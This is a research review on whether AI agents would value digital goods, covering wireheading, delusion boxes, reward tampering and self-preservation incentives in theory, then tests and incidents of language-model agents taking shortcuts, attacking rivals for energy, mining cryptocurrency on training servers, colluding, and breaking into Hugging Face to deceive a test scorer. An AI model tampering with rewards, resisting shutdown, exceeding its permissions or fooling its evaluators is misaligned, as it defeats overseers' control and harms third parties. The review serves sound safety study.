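The agent makes 100 good digital paperclips rather than ten steel ones, even though it values each digital paperclip only half as much as a steel one. If it placed no value on digital paperclips at any level of fidelity, it would make the ten steel ones no matter how far the price of computing fell.

The rule assumes that the values of individual paperclips add up and that the agent can use as many as it can make. An agent with the same resources but a bounded goal of having one paperclip would make a steel one, because that is the most valuable kind.

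This assumption often fails for people. Suppose a buyer gets 60 per cent of the value of a pair of shoes from the brand's story and 40 per cent from having dry feet. The story may be far cheaper to supply, but a second story won't keep the buyer's feet dry, so the buyer still wants the shoes. Cheap digital goods can therefore add to physical ones without replacing them.

### Three digital paperclips

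The following illustrative calculations treat energy as the scarce resource and compare each digital version with a paperclip made from one gram of steel. Making steel from ore typically takes about 20 gigajoules per tonne, or 20 kilojoules per gram. This figure is plausible because separating a gram of iron from the oxygen in its ore takes about 7 kilojoules even in an ideal process, and real furnaces lose a lot of heat.

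If the utility function simply reads a stored count of paperclips, the agent can get the same value by changing that number as by making the paperclips. Making 10³⁰ real paperclips would take about 170 times the mass of the Earth in steel. Storing the number 10³⁰ in binary takes 100 bits, and clearing 100 bits of memory at the Landauer limit releases about 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

A one-megabyte picture contains eight million bits, which take about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules to erase at the Landauer limit. Existing computers use far more energy. They take 1,300 picojoules to fetch 64 bits from memory, so loading the picture takes about 0.16 millijoules. The energy used to make one gram of steel could load about 120 million such pictures.

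Simulating every atom in a one-gram paperclip takes about 1.1 × 10²⁴ bits, if the computer uses 100 bits to describe the position and motion of each of the roughly 1.1 × 10²² iron atoms. Overwriting all of these bits once releases about 3.1 kilojoules. Six updates release slightly less than the 20 kilojoules needed to make the steel, and seven release about 21.7.

Dividing each energy by 20 kilojoules gives the share of a steel paperclip's value that the digital version needs before the agent prefers it:

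| Digital version | Energy at the Landauer limit | Value it needs, compared with steel |
|---|---|---|
| Count of 10³⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ J in total | About 10⁻⁵³ per paperclip counted |
| Picture | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | About 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Every atom, one update | 3.1 kJ | 15% |
| Every atom, seven updates | 21.7 kJ | 108% |

Programs that simulate individual atoms typically advance by about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) per update, so seven updates cover only about seven femtoseconds. Simulating one second would take 10¹⁵ updates and about 3 × 10¹⁸ joules, roughly the energy humanity uses in two days. An agent whose goal required paperclips that behave like steel in every detail would use far less energy by making them from steel.

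If the agent's goal requires only a complete description of a typical paperclip, the simulation needs far fewer resources. Much of a piece of steel is regular crystal, so a short file giving the shape and the repeating pattern could replace most of the list of atoms. A stored description also needs no updates.

Reversible computing could change the result for the simulation too. The usual equations for moving atoms work backwards as well as forwards, so a reversible computer could in principle calculate each new state without erasing the old one. It would release about 3.1 kilojoules when it cleared its memory at the start, and very little for each update after that if it ran slowly and made few errors. The simulated paperclip could then use less energy than the steel one, even after many updates.

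A digital paperclip would still use more matter than a steel one. If the memory stored one bit per atom, it would need 100 atoms for every atom in the steel paperclip. An agent with plenty of energy but little material would therefore choose steel. The rule has to compare how much each option uses of whichever resource the agent would run short of first.

### What a goal can refer to

Digital versions have little or no value under a goal about physical things, such as steel paperclips in a box, trees in a valley or living human bodies.

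Goals about computations, such as calculating pi, can be fully met in digital form. Many goals about experiences could be too, depending on what the experience has to include. For example, a good virtual tour of the Alps may satisfy one traveller but not another who wants to have actually been there.

Some goals refer to a signal inside the agent or the machinery around it, such as a reward or the chess robot's register of won games. The agent can meet such a goal by changing the signal.

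A goal of having an experience can be nearly the same as a goal of receiving a signal. After listing virtual worlds in his 2010 slides, Omohundro asks "But why even do the graphics?" and predicts pressure to simulate ever deeper into the cognitive system. If a traveller wants only the feeling of having seen the Alps, a device that produced that feeling directly would not need to show pictures of mountains.

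People may not be able to tell from an agent's behaviour which of these goals it has. Suppose designers want steel paperclips, and they set the agent's reward by using a camera to count the paperclips in a box. The agent's goal could refer to the paperclips, the camera image or the reward. As long as making paperclips is the only way to affect any of them, the agent behaves the same in all three cases. Its behaviour would differ once it could hold a photograph of paperclips in front of the lens, because that would serve a goal about the image or the reward without producing any paperclips.

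More training with the same reward may not help. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that must work out what its reward is meant to indicate. The agent may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can prove this wrong. It would then have a reason to interfere with how people provide the reward. This argument applies only to agents that treat reward as evidence about their goal, so it gives an agent that already values steel for its own sake no reason to change its mind.

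### When the agent's model of the world changes

Only physical things can meet a goal about physical things, as long as the agent can still identify them. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies what happens when an agent replaces its model of the world, or ontology, with a better one.

His example is an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Its utility function calculates the region's temperature from the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, the function may no longer apply to anything in the model, in which case the agent has to translate its goal before it can plan.

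De Blanc's method is to look for a map, φ, from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. The map can be uncertain, so a new state may correspond to several old ones with different probabilities. The utility of a new state s is then

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o)

where the sum runs over the old states o. To judge a map, the agent translates a state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back. This should give nearly the same answer as making the prediction in the new model. The two models should also predict nearly the same sensory inputs.

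De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or between them. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. In the best result from ten runs of his program, the right end of the new corridor corresponded to the right end of the old one, so the agent's goal stayed the same. The middle position of the new corridor corresponded about equally to the two inner positions of the old one.

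If the agent had instead wanted to stand one step from the right end, the same map would give the fourth of the five positions full utility and the middle one about half. The middle position's value comes from the uncertainty in the translation, not from anyone's choice.

A digital paperclip could get part of a real one's value in the same way. Suppose the agent's old model identified paperclips by their shape and how they bend, and its new model includes both steel paperclips and simulated ones that bend the same way. De Blanc wants the map between the models to depend on how states behave, not on their labels. This is sensible for two models of one corridor, but an accurate simulation behaves much like the thing it copies, so such a map might give the simulated paperclips some value. The agent could avoid this confusion if its goal also depended on differences between steel and simulated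 paperclips, such as what happens when someone puts one on a scale.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. His corridor example therefore shows that a goal can survive a change of model, but not that a complicated goal would.

Programmers could avoid the problem by defining utility in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, because these stay the same when the agent's model changes. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter did this in AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that maximises the values arriving through its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about changes in the world, the reward only stands in for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate whatever produces the reward.

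### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which agents would deceive themselves if they could. Their agents resemble AIXI, which considers every computable world consistent with what it has observed and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Between the agent and the world, Ring and Orseau place a delusion box, which stands for any mechanism that lets an agent change its inputs before it receives them. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but at each step the agent can give it a new program. Four agents differ in what gives them utility:

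| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward signal | Sets the reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy its goal | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next input correctly | Produces an easily predicted sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible worlds | Does not use it consistently |

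The reward-seeking agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Suppose it believes with probability p that it has found a delusion box, and that it would get an average reward of r without using one. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most 1 − p(1 − r), even if the agent would get the maximum reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box by the time

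p > 1/(2 − r)

At r = 0.5, this means a probability of two-thirds, and at r = 0.9, about 91 per cent. A higher honest reward can delay the switch, but an agent that becomes sure enough of the box will use it unless its honest reward is already perfect.

The result for the goal-seeking agent is more surprising because its goal may sound like one about the world. Its utility function checks only whether a sequence of observations meets the goal, so a faked sequence works as well as a real one. The agent also prefers to finish early because each extra step halves the value of success. If achieving the goal takes ten steps and faking it takes three, the agent uses the box once the probability that faking will work exceeds 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8 per cent. "Fill the box with paperclips" can therefore be a digital goal if the programmers define it by what the camera records.

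The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the delusion box because it learns nothing from inputs that it made up. Ring and Orseau suggest that this agent may be the best suited to a general AI. Its goal would give it a reason to keep studying the real world, but that might not make it safe for people, because learning as much as possible would give it uses for laboratories, energy and anything it could take apart to study.

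Ring and Orseau argue informally for most of these results and give proofs where they can. Their main agents have unlimited computing power, so the results show what follows from a utility function when an agent optimises it very well, but not how soon a system with limited computing power would find a way to change its inputs.

### Tampering with rewards

In practice, the reward function is a program that calculates the reward from information about the world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways an agent can get a false reward. The agent can tamper with the program's input, as it does with a delusion box, or it can change the program directly. In the paperclip example, it could tamper with the input by holding a photograph in front of the camera, or change the program by editing the code that counts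 paperclips.

The second method is possible in principle in some versions of the game Super Mario, where a bug lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game by performing certain sequences of moves. A sufficiently capable agent might use this bug to set its score directly.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid world containing rocks and diamonds. The designers want the agent to collect diamonds, but its reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain tiles.

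Suppose an agent can collect two rocks and one diamond. Each rock gives a reward of 1 and the diamond gives −1, so the agent can get 2 by collecting only the rocks. If it changes the diamond's reward to 1 and collects everything, it gets 3. If it lets the user correct the reward function, so that rocks give −1 and the diamond gives 1, it can get only 1. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will therefore change the diamond's reward and collect all three objects.

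One solution is for the agent to judge future outcomes by its current reward function. Collecting everything would then score 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, less than the 2 it gets from the rocks alone, so the agent has no reason to change the diamond's reward. But such an agent may also stop people from correcting its reward function. In the grid world, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

Everitt and colleagues solve this by having the agent plan as though its reward function would never change, so it has no reason to avoid the user or step on the tiles. If the user corrects the function, the agent plans with the new version. In the grid world, it collects diamonds as intended. This design makes correction easier, but it gives the agent no reason to protect a good reward function from accidents.

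Another solution is an agent that treats the user's actions as evidence about an intended reward function that the agent can't change. It goes to the user as soon as it can if it knows that the user's correction is trustworthy. Its remaining incentive is to get more information, which is usually helpful, but Everitt and colleagues warn that this incentive could also lead the agent to interrogate someone by force.

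These designs depend on assumptions about the world, such as that the reward function affects events only through the agent's own decisions. If other agents can read the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The method can rule out an incentive to tamper under the stated assumptions, but it can't prove that a particular agent has such an incentive.

### Pointing the goal at the world

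An agent has no incentive for either type of tampering if its utility function refers to the state of the world and it knows that tampering leaves that state unchanged. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls such agents utility agents. "Wireheading", a common name for an agent taking control of its own reward, recalls 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the reward circuits in their brains and stopped eating.

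Hibbard had proposed a way to build such an agent in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). The agent learns a model of its environment from its observations, and its utility depends on the state of the environment in that model. If it puts a photograph in front of the camera, its model should still show an empty box, so its utility does not rise. Hibbard supported the proposal with examples. A later summary, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that the agent needs an accurate model. An error in the model, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer, can be a more immediate danger than wireheading.

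The harder problem is deciding what in the model should have value. A hand-written utility function may leave something out, and de Blanc's example shows that it may stop making sense when the model changes. The 2016 paper proposes treating rewards as evidence about an unknown true utility function, so that the agent can learn its goal without aiming for the reward itself.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) reports that basing utility on the agent's own evaluation of possible futures, rather than on the reward it expects to receive, removes the wireheading problem. But it warns that learning human values creates a similar problem elsewhere, because "anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked." For example, an agent that has to satisfy human preferences might drug people to make its job easier.

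Experiments with language models have produced milder forms of these failures. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) compared models whose grades for their own work determined their reward with models that graded themselves in the same way but were rewarded independently of those grades. When the grades determined the reward, they rose almost to the maximum while accuracy stayed low. This effect was strongest when the models summarised text. In the other models, reward continued to follow accuracy.

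This is good evidence that control over a reward channel matters, because the prompts were the same in both groups. It is weaker evidence about the models' goals, because training directly reinforced high grades. A model could learn to give high grades without representing reward as a goal or planning to take control of it.

A 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues came closer to reward-function tampering. They trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on, and some models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, reports that this happened in less than 1 per cent of cases, but that further training against cheating did not eliminate it. It cautions that such a series of tasks might not arise in ordinary training.

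### Why a self-rewarding agent may still want physical resources

An agent that can set its own reward to the maximum may still acquire physical resources to protect itself. *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) explains an argument from Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) that an agent that depends on people for its rewards would try to replace them with a more reliable mechanism. Such a mechanism needs power and repairs, and the agent may need resources to maintain it and to prevent people from switching it off.

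Ring and Orseau's second model, in which the environment can rewrite the agent's code, supports this conclusion. In a simplified case, any change to the code turns the agent into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and receives no reward. The agent can use the delusion box to get the maximum reward at every step, but only while its code remains intact. The optimal reward-seeking agent therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

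Suppose an agent gives itself a reward of 1 each year and faces the same risk of permanent shutdown every year. If the risk is q and the annual discount factor is γ, its expected total is 1/(1 − γ(1 − q)):

| Yearly risk of shutdown | Total without discounting | Total when γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 100 | 9.2 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.9 |

The reward takes almost no energy to produce, but the agent could have a strong reason to acquire backup power, spare computers and guards, because these could reduce the risk at each step that the reward permanently stops. Without discounting, each tenfold reduction in that risk multiplies the expected total reward by ten. With a discount factor of 0.9, reducing the risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent increases the total by only about 8 per cent.

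Cohen and colleagues' argument leads to a similar conclusion about energy. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently advanced reward-seeking agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food. This requires an agent that can win that competition and considers even small reductions in risk worth the effort. A weaker agent would make its own shutdown more likely by seizing power stations, so it might do better to hide on a server.

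Some self-deceiving agents would also be poor at defending themselves. The reward-seeking agent needs to falsify only its reward and can still see the rest of the world. The prediction-seeking agent has to replace all its observations with predictable ones, so it can't see danger approaching. Looking for threats would mean receiving inputs that it might fail to predict. Ring and Orseau think it may still find the delusion box appealing.

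A reward signal without an upper limit would give an agent another use for matter. If the agent's utility is the number stored in a binary register, each additional bit roughly doubles the maximum, since n bits can hold a number up to 2ⁿ − 1. The agent could therefore keep turning matter into memory, even though everything it valued was digital. Limiting the reward to 1, as Ring and Orseau do, removes the reason to build a larger register, but the agent would still have a reason to protect its existing one.

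## What tests and incidents show about existing AI systems

Many existing AI systems are language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and then from further training on conversations and tasks. Researchers can run one as an agent and observe which resources it acquires and under what conditions.

An observation counts as instrumental acquisition if three things are true:

1. The system takes more than its task or instructions call for.
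2. It takes the extra because this helps with something it is trying to achieve.
3. It stops when taking more no longer helps.

A system that rents ten servers because someone told it to is only following instructions, which doesn't show that AI systems acquire resources to help them reach other goals. The key-collecting agent doesn't show this either, because it kept collecting keys when extra ones were useless.

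The same behaviour can have several other explanations. A language model may be imitating its training text, which includes many people and fictional machines that hoard supplies and fight to stay alive. The prompt may suggest the behaviour. Training may have rewarded similar acts, so the system repeats them out of something like habit. Or the system may make a mistake, such as misreading its instructions.

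*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) recounts that in early shutdown experiments, models working on simple maths tasks often sabotaged attempts to shut them down. A later analysis attributed much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and prompt wording.

### A test that separates usefulness from other causes

Suppose researchers ask an agent to finish a job on its own machine while another team's idle server is within reach. The instructions forbid using that server. In half of the runs, the server would cut the time the job takes by half. In the other half it would make no difference, because the job spends most of its time waiting for files to arrive. The researchers also vary the goal, so that some agents forecast the weather and others sort photographs or check proofs. The explanations predict different results:

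| Explanation | If the server helps | If the server makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental acquisition | Takes it for many different goals | Leaves it alone |
| Imitation of text | Takes it when the situation resembles a familiar story | The same |
| Suggestion in the prompt | Takes it when the wording hints at it | The same |
| Habit from training | Takes it in jobs like those in training | Usually the same |
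| Error | Takes it now and then | The same |

If agents took the server in 40 per cent of the runs where it helped and 5 per cent of the runs where it didn't, its usefulness would explain most of the taking. If the second figure were 38 per cent, usefulness would explain almost none of it.

The researchers would have to tell the agent how long the job would take on each machine, since it might otherwise take a useless server thinking it would help. They could also make the server useless halfway through a run to see whether the agent gives it up.

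Training might have taught the agent to take servers only when a job is slow, and in familiar jobs this habit would look just like calculation. Researchers should therefore include some goals unlike anything in training, but they can't be sure they have done so without access to the training data.

### What models write about imagined situations

InstrumentalEval, which Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025, is a set of 76 written scenarios. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) lists its six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. Resource acquisition is not one of them, though hacking and copying could give a system more computing power. The model being tested only writes an answer, which a second model judges, so it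 can get a high score without taking any resources.

Some of the scenarios invite the behaviour they test for. In one, the model must make a climate conference succeed and receives information that influential sceptics plan to attend. The prompt also contains a request for the model's plans, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice".

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) measured how much the wording matters by adding one of two short endings to the scenarios. One ending encouraged the model to finish its objective without interruption and keep control of the resources it needed. The other told it to be transparent and accept human overrides, and ruled out deception and copying itself. The judge labelled 81.7 per cent of the answers from Qwen3-30B Instruct, an open model, as instrumental with the first ending and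 2.8 per cent with the second. For the base version of the same model, which has no training in following instructions, the share fell less, from 60 to 25.4 per cent.

This is strong evidence that a prompt can produce or remove such answers. It does not quite refute the instrumental explanation, because an ending that forbids deception also changes what the model is supposed to achieve, and an agent whose goal was to follow instructions would also answer differently. The comparison is between two endings, so it doesn't show how the models respond to the scenarios as written.

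Alparslan and colleagues used the same scenarios to study whether reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined towards instrumental behaviour, as one might expect because it directly rewards success. They tested OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers released versions from different stages of training. The model first learned from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally from rewards for solutions that a program could check, such as those in maths and coding.

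| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After comparisons | 38.2% |
| 200 steps of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| 800 steps | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The share of such answers from a larger model in the same family also fell, from 35.5 per cent before the comparisons to 22.4 per cent at the end of reinforcement learning.

The results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always strengthens instrumental tendencies. Alparslan and colleagues point out that rewarding a model for correct maths or code gives it little direct incentive to acquire resources or preserve itself. Training on long tasks in which extra resources raise the score might have a different effect.

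The exact percentages are unreliable. Each scenario accounts for 1.3 percentage points, and two judging models agreed on only 55 per cent of the answers at the 200-step peak, compared with 88 per cent for the final version. The decline could also mean that the model wrote down such reasoning less often but would still act the same way.

### Language models competing for energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had eight language models control agents on a grid, in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a 1996 model of agents competing for resources. Moving used two units of energy and staying still used one, and an agent that ran out died. Agents could collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

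In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each, and there was no other energy on the grid. Agents run by GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and agents run by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's rate fell to 17 per cent and Flash's to zero, while Pro's stayed the same.

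These percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that each model had only six trials per prompt. If so, Flash's fall from 50 per cent to zero is a difference of three trials. Masumori and Ikegami's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive is poorly supported, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test.

The prompt also named the behaviour by telling agents that they would die without energy and could "attack and kill" others to get it. Masumori and Ikegami got similar results with milder wordings, but these still listed attacking as an option. They attribute the behaviour to training on human text, which is full of reasoning about survival. The change in GPT-4o's behaviour when the prompt mentioned a game fits this imitation explanation well.

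Agents in the energy test had no assigned goal, so if they took energy as a means to some goal, it was one the researchers had neither set nor measured. In another experiment, the researchers told agents to collect treasure to the north. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when it had to cross poison that would soon kill it. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in both conditions.

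An agent that valued survival only as a means of getting the treasure would have no reason to give up the treasure to survive. GPT-4o might have retreated because it expected to die before reaching the treasure. Otherwise, its retreat suggests that it was imitating people or treating survival as a goal in itself.

Masumori and Ikegami also observed that agents run by GPT-4.1-mini mostly stayed put once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit. This is what one would expect if more energy had stopped being useful to them. Agents run by GPT-4o kept exploring, but exploring isn't hoarding, so this doesn't show that they sought energy for its own sake.

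### Taking shortcuts in office work

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed a test to avoid suggesting the behaviour it measures. It has seven tasks that a company might give an assistant, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget is too small. The agent can reduce the service's use of resources and ask for an extension, or it can move credits from another team without the required approval. In another, the agent has to submit a job before a deadline and could use an account that nobody assigned to it, which has a larger share of GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Other shortcuts include disabling a scheduled shutdown and leaving hidden notes for future sessions.

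Each task has eight versions, which vary factors such as monitoring, the clarity of the rules and the importance of success. In two of them, the agent has permission to take the shortcut, but it is useful in only one. This pair is the closest to the server test because the shortcut's usefulness changes while the permission stays the same.

A program checks the state of files and accounts after each run, so the main results do not depend on grading by another model. Each of ten models did every version of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1 per cent). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, taking the shortcut in 17 per cent of their runs, compared with about 2 per cent for the other eight models.

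Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points, or 33 more cases in 210 runs. The models were therefore more likely to break a rule when they couldn't finish the task any other way. The instrumental explanation predicts this, but so does the explanation that training had rewarded the models for finishing tasks.

Telling the models that success was critical didn't have a comparable effect. The official procedure was available in those versions, so a model that expected to succeed by following it had little to gain from the shortcut, however important the task was. The result therefore doesn't necessarily count against instrumental reasoning, even though a more valuable success should justify more rule-breaking.

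Only some of the shortcuts involve taking a resource, so the 5.1 per cent figure is not a rate of resource acquisition. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues use the term "instrumental-convergence behaviour" for the type of action and do not claim to know its cause. They cite earlier work by Hopman and colleagues, which also found low rates in realistic scenarios, including some about acquiring resources. That work also found that prompts encouraging models to act independently had a large effect.

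*PropensityBench* (2025), by contrast, puts models under strong pressure. In one type of pressure, the agent has 95 to 99 per cent of its processing power left at the lowest level and less than 1 per cent at the highest. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, models in this benchmark often chose dangerous tools under pressure. Such a test can show how models react to scarcity, but a prompt that threatens an agent's processing power also draws the agent's attention to that resource.

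### Running a computer system

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, scored resource acquisition separately from other kinds of power-seeking. They put seven models in charge of a Linux machine and gave them ten maintenance tasks in a row. A judging model compared each system's actions with the minimum the task required. Resource acquisition would include, for example, diverting computing time from other programs or collecting data unnecessarily.

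The judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks for power-seeking of any kind. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of these, or 1.4 per cent of all tasks. The average score for resource acquisition was 0.87 per cent, and GPT-5 mini had the highest score of any model, at 3.7 per cent.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall rate, about 5.6 per cent after correction, partly because some of its errors looked like power-seeking. It had access to the names of upcoming tasks, and after finishing one task it would start the next before receiving instructions, guessing what to do from the name. Azarm and colleagues considered some of the flagged behaviour to be hallucination, meaning that the model acted on made-up information.

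Even a low rate of power-seeking per task can matter when a system does many tasks. If each task carried an independent 1.4 per cent chance of power-seeking, a system that did 100 tasks would have about a 76 per cent chance of seeking power at least once. But most of these incidents might be as minor as keeping an unnecessary permission.

The low rate is weak evidence against instrumental convergence, because the models could complete the chosen tasks without acquiring anything extra, so an agent that took things only when they helped would often have taken nothing. In some runs, the researchers warned the model that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tasks. The judge flagged 7 of 700 tasks with this warning alone, compared with 14 of 700 without any warning. These counts are too small to show that the warning reduced power-seeking, but there is no sign that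 it increased power-seeking.

When Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate was close to the 70 per cent threshold, it often went back to fix tasks it had failed, and it did this much more often when the researchers had threatened termination. It said openly that it was trying to stay above the threshold. This resembles instrumental reasoning about survival, but the model did extra work rather than acquiring extra resources.

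Power-seeking was more common on tasks that took longer. The rate was 8.7 per cent when a model used 16 to 20 turns and 1.0 per cent when it used five or fewer. Grok 4 Fast, which usually gave up on difficult tasks after four or five turns, was never flagged for power-seeking. Yudkowsky expects developers to train for persistence, so this pattern could become more important. But a longer attempt also gives a model more chances to make mistakes.

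To check whether the judge could recognise power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and resist termination. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, which shows that it can detect obvious cases, but not that it would notice subtle ones. The researchers had also told the judge to ignore unnecessary use of administrator rights where this was standard practice. Human reviewers found no missed cases in a sample of the unflagged tasks, and the researchers assumed the same was true of the rest.

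### Computing power used to mine cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), a report by the team that built the AI agent ROME, describes an incident in which the agent diverted computing power during training. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious activity on the team's servers. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attack, but then found that the times of the alerts matched episodes in the agent's logs when it had run its own code. The agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside address. The team also observed that it had used their GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations in return for digital money.

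The prompts had not asked for mining and the tasks did not require it, so the agent clearly used more resources than its instructions called for. It is much less clear whether it did so because mining served some goal. The team calls the behaviour one of several "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, but names no goal that the money would have served. Mining also took computing power away from the agent's own training.

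The agent might instead have been reproducing something from its training data. Reinforcement learning makes a system try many different actions, and a model trained on a lot of code may be able to write a mining program. The firewall alerts recurred intermittently across runs, with no clear pattern in time, which fits such accidental exploration at least as well as a plan. It is less likely that the agent mined because training had rewarded mining, since mining would have had to improve its score on tasks that didn't need it.

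*Let It Flow* does not report how much computing capacity the agent diverted, how often it did so, or whether it earned anything. The agent's reasoning just before it started mining would be better evidence of its purpose, as would a test of whether it mined more when money could help with its task.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents were mainly trying to understand how a cybersecurity test's automatic scorer worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* instead reported that they broke in to steal solutions to the test.

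In this test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the required data without breaking into the target. They wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the data, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer and searched Hugging Face for clues.

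According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. In their recorded reasoning, they linked the attack to the goal of passing the test. This makes it much better evidence of instrumental behaviour than the mining incident, for which no such reasoning is public. Many of the agents had no legitimate way to succeed, much like those in the office tasks where the official procedure was blocked.

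Some of what the agents obtained would count as resources in the usual sense of things useful for many goals. They gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems. They also ran programs on a cloud computer that someone else was renting, and shared that computer with one another. Information about one test's scorer is not a resource in this sense, because it is of little use for anything else. Under Benson-Tilsen and Soares's broader definition, in which a resource is anything that makes actions possible, access to Hugging Face's servers would also count.

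The agents therefore acquired resources for a particular purpose, and the incident does not show that they would have kept accumulating access after passing the test. It is also weak evidence about whether agents with different final goals converge on the same behaviour, because these agents had different programs to break into but were all trying to get a pass from the same kind of scorer.

Activity on Hugging Face had fallen sharply by the morning of 12 July. METR attributes this partly to the lack of useful results, which would make sense if the agents wanted access only to get information. But many of the agents' runs had ended by then, including those of every central coordinator METR identified, so the decline doesn't show that the agents would have stopped on their own.

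Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others. An agent that pursued only its own score would normally have no reason to do this. The agents that recruited volunteers often approached those that were nearly out of time, and one recruiter argued that the volunteer had no score left to lose. METR also reports that the agents were generally inclined to help other agents, so passing the test was probably not the only influence on them.

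Training may have encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI has said its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, but METR's investigation did not cover that period or how the behaviour arose. The agents included an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation, estimates that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5 per cent of the activity.

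The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of individual runs. The records were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to analyse most of them, and METR describes these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says that the report notes any removal important to its conclusions. About 7 per cent of the records contained commands that the agents had falsified, all on a small scale as far as the investigators could see. A model's written reasoning may also differ from what produced its actions, although here it agrees with what the agents spent most of their effort on.

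The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones. Without such investigations, counting incidents can't show how many involved an AI system acquiring resources as a means to another goal.

### Whether these systems prefer digital means

All the systems in these tests and incidents acted through computers. An agent that can only write text and run commands must use digital means, whatever it prefers, so its behaviour is not evidence that it would choose digital means over physical ones.

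The agents that attacked Hugging Face tested their methods before relying on them, as the planning claim predicts. But the tests and the actions they were preparing for were all digital, so the agents never had to choose between simulating something and building it. The hardware claim has even less support. ROME's agent used the team's existing chips to mine cryptocurrency, which turned computing power into money. The hardware claim predicts the opposite, that an agent would turn money and materials into more computing power.

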